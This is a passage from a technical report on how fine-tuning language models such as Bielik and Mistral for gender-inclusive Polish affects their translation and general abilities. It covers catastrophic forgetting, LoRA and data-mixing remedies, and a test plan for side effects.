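The predictions are close but all slightly low, as expected if some of the extra text matched the reference by chance. A garbled translation of the right length could also have low BLEU and chrF scores, but it would get many whole words wrong and so score even lower on chrF++, which also counts words and pairs of words. Mistral-Nemo's chrF++ after training was 39.25, almost the same as its chrF of 39.89.

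The Mistral models could therefore probably still translate into English but sometimes failed to stop at the end of the translation. These failures need not have been frequent, because BLEU and chrF are normally computed from totals for the whole test set. If 85 out of 100 translations were the correct 100 words long and the other 15 ran on to 3,000 words, the total output would be more than five times the correct length.

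Bielik-11B's scores for translation into Polish suggest the opposite fault. With Polish requests, its chrF fell from 71.78 to 55.08. With English requests, chrF also fell to 55.92, but BLEU rose to 35.04. Missing text can explain this. If a model translates only a share $c$ of the text, its chrF is multiplied by $5c/(4+c)$ and its BLEU by $e^{1-1/c}$, BLEU's standard penalty for short output.

Wróbel's winning competition entry had a chrF of 80.25 and a BLEU of 58.40 on the same task. A model that translated equally well but left out 35% of the text would have a chrF of about 56 and a BLEU of about 34, close to the trained Bielik's scores. Before training, the English requests seem to have made Bielik write about 50% too much, which lowers BLEU more than chrF. Training may have made it leave out text instead.

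These are estimates, and reading 50 of the outputs would be a better test. A translation that omits a third of a treaty is useless whatever the reason. But a developer could fix a problem with when the model stops much more easily than a loss of ability in Polish or English, and might not need new examples to do it.

### The untuned model with a better prompt

Wróbel's entry shows how well an untuned Bielik model can translate. Wróblewska gives its official scores in her overview of the competition. The table compares them with the earlier results for Bielik-11B, again for requests in Polish.

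| Version and method | Polish to English (BLEU) | English to Polish (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, request only | 47.6 | 41.5 |
| 2.3, best result with worked examples | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| 2.3, trained on IPIS, no system prompt | 55.2 | 34.3 |
| 2.6, Wróbel's prompt | 80.3 | 55.5 |

Wróbel used a newer version of the model, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from his prompt. His JSON format probably helped by keeping comments out of the translation.

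Memorisation may also have raised the scores. The test passages come mainly from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Treaty on European Union, as Wróbel explains in the *Proceedings of the PolEval 2025 Workshop* (2025). Their official English versions have been public for years, so they may have been in a model's pretraining data. Given the inclusive Polish text of an article, the model could then reproduce the official English. A BLEU of 80 is unusually high for a fresh translation, since two good translators would rarely choose so many of the same phrases. The official Polish versions are public as well, and a model that had memorised them would need only to add the inclusive forms when translating into Polish.

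Wróbel also warns that these scores mostly measure general translation quality, so a fluent system that ignored the norm could score higher than a weaker one that followed it. A high score is much stronger evidence that a model translates EU law well than that it writes inclusive Polish well.

Even so, these results give a developer with only 1,728 translation examples no reason to train on them before trying a good prompt. Prompting takes little effort and doesn't affect the model's other abilities.

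### Eighteen tests of GPT-3

In their PALMS project, Solaiman and Dennison used 80 written answers to teach GPT-3 positions on sensitive topics. They gave the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, 18 tests of general ability before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 99.94 | 99.94 | 0.00 |
| Three-digit addition | 94.84 | 94.24 | −0.60 |
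| Four-digit addition | 90.79 | 89.50 | −1.29 |
| Five-digit addition | 90.45 | 88.70 | −1.75 |
| Six-digit addition | 78.64 | 76.55 | −2.09 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.10 | 98.25 | +0.15 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.45 | 94.15 | −0.30 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 89.89 | 89.85 | −0.04 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 82.40 | 84.10 | +1.70 |
| Six-digit subtraction | 73.94 | 73.60 | −0.34 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 26.24 | 25.04 | −1.20 |
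| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 22.10 | 20.64 | −1.46 |
| Adding up the digits of a number | 7.54 | 7.80 | +0.26 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 84.25 | 83.50 | −0.75 |
| Quizbowl (trivia) | 72.90 | 74.30 | +1.40 |
| Anagrams | 41.40 | 40.80 | −0.60 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | 79.20 | 79.50 | +0.30 |
| SAT analogies | 64.40 | 64.70 | +0.30 |

In their summary, Solaiman and Dennison report that 12 of the 18 changes were within one percentage point, five were within two and one was within three. They count 12 scores below the original model's and six above. The scores they report give slightly different counts. Eleven changes were within one point, six within two and one within three, and 11 scores fell, six rose and one stayed the same.

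A sign test shows whether such a split could be chance. If training had no real effect, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to six, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{17}} \sum_{k=11}^{17} \binom{17}{k} \approx 0.33.$$

With the summary's 12-to-six split, the p-value is about 0.24. Either way, chance could easily produce the result. The test is weak because it ignores the sizes of the changes and treats the 18 scores as independent, although 13 of them involve arithmetic. On addition problems, the loss grows with every extra digit, from zero at two digits to 2.09 points at six. That could be a small real loss, but five-digit subtraction improved by almost as much.

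PALMS is weak evidence that IPIS training is harmless, because it changed the model so little. It trained the largest model for only 40 steps (two passes over 80 examples, four per step), at a learning rate of 0.000002. Wróblewska and Żuk trained their proofreading models for up to 8,800 steps at ten times that rate, although they trained only LoRA's added matrices. The PALMS tests were also in English and mostly about numbers, so a model could pass them all and still have become worse at writing letters in Polish.

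Solaiman and Dennison did not give these tests to their control model, trained on neutral passages, so even if the losses on addition problems are real, we can't tell whether the chosen values caused them or any fine-tuning would have. They also compared a few answers by hand, including summaries of a story about a goat. The model trained on the chosen values summarised it better, but they had picked each example from ten outputs.

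### How forgetting happens

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. It does so to reduce the loss on the new examples, and that loss doesn't measure damage to skills the examples don't use.

The size of the damage depends on how far the weights move and in which direction. Let $F(\theta)$ be the model's penalty on some old task, such as summarising, when its weights are $\theta_0$. If fine-tuning adds a small change $\Delta$, then

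$$F(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx F(\theta_0) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the old penalty and $H$ is its curvature. If earlier training has made the model about as good at the old task as it can get, the slope is close to zero and almost all the damage comes from the last term. Halving the change to the weights then cuts the damage to a quarter. Even a large change does little harm in a direction where $H$ is small, which is why a model can learn a great deal without forgetting much.

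Fine-tuning can also improve a skill the model already had, because the released models could still do better on some tasks. This may be part of why four of the seven IPIS models got better at translating into English.

Training on IPIS could also teach a model to treat any request with a long text as a proofreading job. After thousands of proofreading examples, a model asked to summarise a page might return the whole page with gender stars added, even though it still knows how to summarise. A developer can distinguish this from real forgetting by putting a few example summaries in the prompt and checking whether the model can then summarise the page.

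### What earlier studies of forgetting found

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers found that reinforcement learning from human preferences made the model better at following instructions but worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this loss an "alignment tax".

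Most of the later models relevant here used LoRA, which limits how the weights can change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Dan Biderman and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. LoRA usually gained less in the new subject, but it kept more of the model's performance on common-sense questions. IPIS training probably did less damage with LoRA than it would have without it, although the Mistral scores show that LoRA does not always prevent damage.

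In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities *on the new task* had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning moves them less because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In a small experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct answers closest to what the model would have written anyway.

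This is encouraging for proofreading, where the model's probabilities need to change mainly at the new endings. A letter written by an annotator, however, differs from the model's own letter in almost every sentence, so training on it teaches the model the annotator's whole style along with the norm.

A developer who wants to add ordinary letters to the training set could therefore have the untuned model itself draft them and have annotators correct only the gendered forms. The model would then have little to learn except the norm. This would also avoid the main objection to machine-written examples, that they pass on another model's habits. But training on its own drafts would reinforce the model's faults, so annotators should discard bad letters.

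### Ways to limit the loss

Two remedies add a term to the penalty that training lowers:

$$L = L_{\text{norm}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{general}} + \beta\, D.$$

$L_{\text{norm}}$ is the usual penalty on the inclusive examples, and $L_{\text{general}}$ is the same kind of penalty on other material, such as ordinary questions and answers. $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the released model. The developer chooses $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

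Ouyang and colleagues tried both methods with InstructGPT. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the losses and hardly affected how much people liked the answers. Raising the penalty for drift worked less well. Even at 100 times its normal strength, the penalty did not restore the scores on two reading tests, and it made the model learn less from the human preferences. The team applied the penalty to the requests the model was training on, where training is meant to cause some drift. Applying it to unrelated requests instead might work better.

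For IPIS, mixing in general examples looks like the best first choice. The developer needs varied Polish and English requests, including summaries and ordinary translations, so that training still covers long-text tasks other than proofreading. If the original instruction data are not public, the untuned model can write the answers. The number of examples needed for a norm like this one is unknown. A developer could start with 2,500, about a tenth of the proofreading set, and add more if the tests still show a loss.

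Lowering the rank or the learning rate is easier. Majczyk's models at ranks 32 and 64 learned the norm at least as well as his model at rank 128, so a developer can reduce the rank without an obvious loss of inclusivity. But he did not test other abilities, and a low rank limits the complexity of the change to the weights but not its size.

Results for Bielik-7B are a reason for caution about relying on small adapters, since the smaller of two adapters did not prevent low translation scores. Wróblewska and Żuk trained the model on the IPIS translation examples at rank 128, and its BLEU for translation into English rose from 39.0 to 49.1. Czajka trained it on the same examples at rank 64, with a scaling factor one-eighth as large. According to Wróblewska, his model scored only 26.5 into English and 13.7 from English, compared with the untuned model's 39.0 and 28.1. A model that left out much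 of the text could also score this low, so the cause may be the way he generated the translations.

With LoRA, the developer can also reduce the change after training by multiplying the added matrices by a number $s$ between 0 and 1. By the approximation above, $s = 0.5$ would leave a quarter of the damage to a skill that was at its best before training, while the model might keep more than half of its inclusive forms. The developer can try five values of $s$ without any new training. Nobody has published results for the IPIS models at different values of $s$, and the approximation may fail for changes as large as theirs.

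Because the adapter is removable, a service can also load it only for proofreading. Performance on other tasks is then unaffected, but the model is no longer inclusive by default. This suits a publisher that wants a proofreading tool.

### A test plan for side effects

The easiest first step is to run the released IPIS models and their starting models on existing Polish tests. Ociepa and colleagues evaluated Bielik on three that would be useful: the Open PL LLM Leaderboard, a Polish version of the conversation test MT-Bench, and a test of Polish language and culture called PLCC. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), a report on the newer Bielik v3 models, adds INCLUDE, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and Belebele, a reading test.

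For a new project, the developer should compare three models:

- the untuned model;
- the model trained on the norm;
- the spelling-correction control already suggested for the test of opinions, trained with the same settings.

The control model's training texts should have about as many changed words each as the inclusive model's. The difference between the control and the untuned model then shows the loss in general ability from this kind of fine-tuning, and the difference between the two trained models shows the loss from the norm itself. If both trained models lose five points, the developer should change the settings or mix in general examples. If only the inclusive model does, the inclusive examples are the problem. The developer should repeat both training runs at least three times.

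To test how well the model follows instructions, some requests should have conditions that a program can check, such as a summary in exactly three sentences or an answer in JSON. The program should also measure how much of each summary is copied from the source, to catch a model that proofreads the source instead of summarizing it. MT-Bench uses another language model as the judge, which may score answers higher or lower just because they contain asterisks. The developer can reduce that problem by having people convert the inclusive forms to standard Polish before the judge scores the answers.

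**Knowledge.** Multiple-choice questions in Polish, plus some in English, are enough for a first check. The Bielik v3 report shows why other languages matter. Its main 11-billion-parameter model scored 69.0 on the Polish part of INCLUDE and 64.8 on average across 20 European languages. The variant with a tokenizer designed for Polish scored 64.2 and 53.9, a drop of 4.8 points in Polish and 10.9 on average. A developer who tested only Polish would have missed most of the loss, although changing a tokenizer is a much bigger intervention than teaching a norm.

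The translation test should use recent texts from outside EU law, so that the model can't reproduce an official version from memory. A model that writes inclusive Polish will lose points against a reference in standard Polish even if its translation is excellent. For ordinary translation into Polish, the developer should commission inclusive references too, or ask bilingual readers to judge whether the meaning is preserved. The results should also include the length of each translation divided by the length of its reference, which would have shown whether Mistral-Nemo failed to stop and whether Bielik-11B left text out.

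To assess fluency, coherence and meaning, readers should compare letters, stories and summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They should judge the inclusive forms separately, because a reader who dislikes gender stars may otherwise mark down a well-written letter.

The developer should decide before testing how large a loss is acceptable, because it is easy to dismiss a three-point fall as small after seeing it. A limit of two points on each knowledge test would be reasonable for many uses, though a hospital or a court might want a stricter one. Bielik-11B gained 15.5 points on the Polish part of INCLUDE between versions 2 and 3, so a two-point loss would undo about an eighth of that gain.

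The test also has to be large enough to enforce the limit. Suppose both models answer the same 900 questions. Training turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones, for a net loss of 20 questions, or 2.2 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{60+40}}{900} \approx 2.2 \text{ points},$$

so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to more than four points. That result neither passes nor fails a two-point limit. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 4,300 questions if the same share of answers changed. The model should pass only if the loss *plus* the margin stays under the limit, because otherwise a developer could pass any model by using a very small test.
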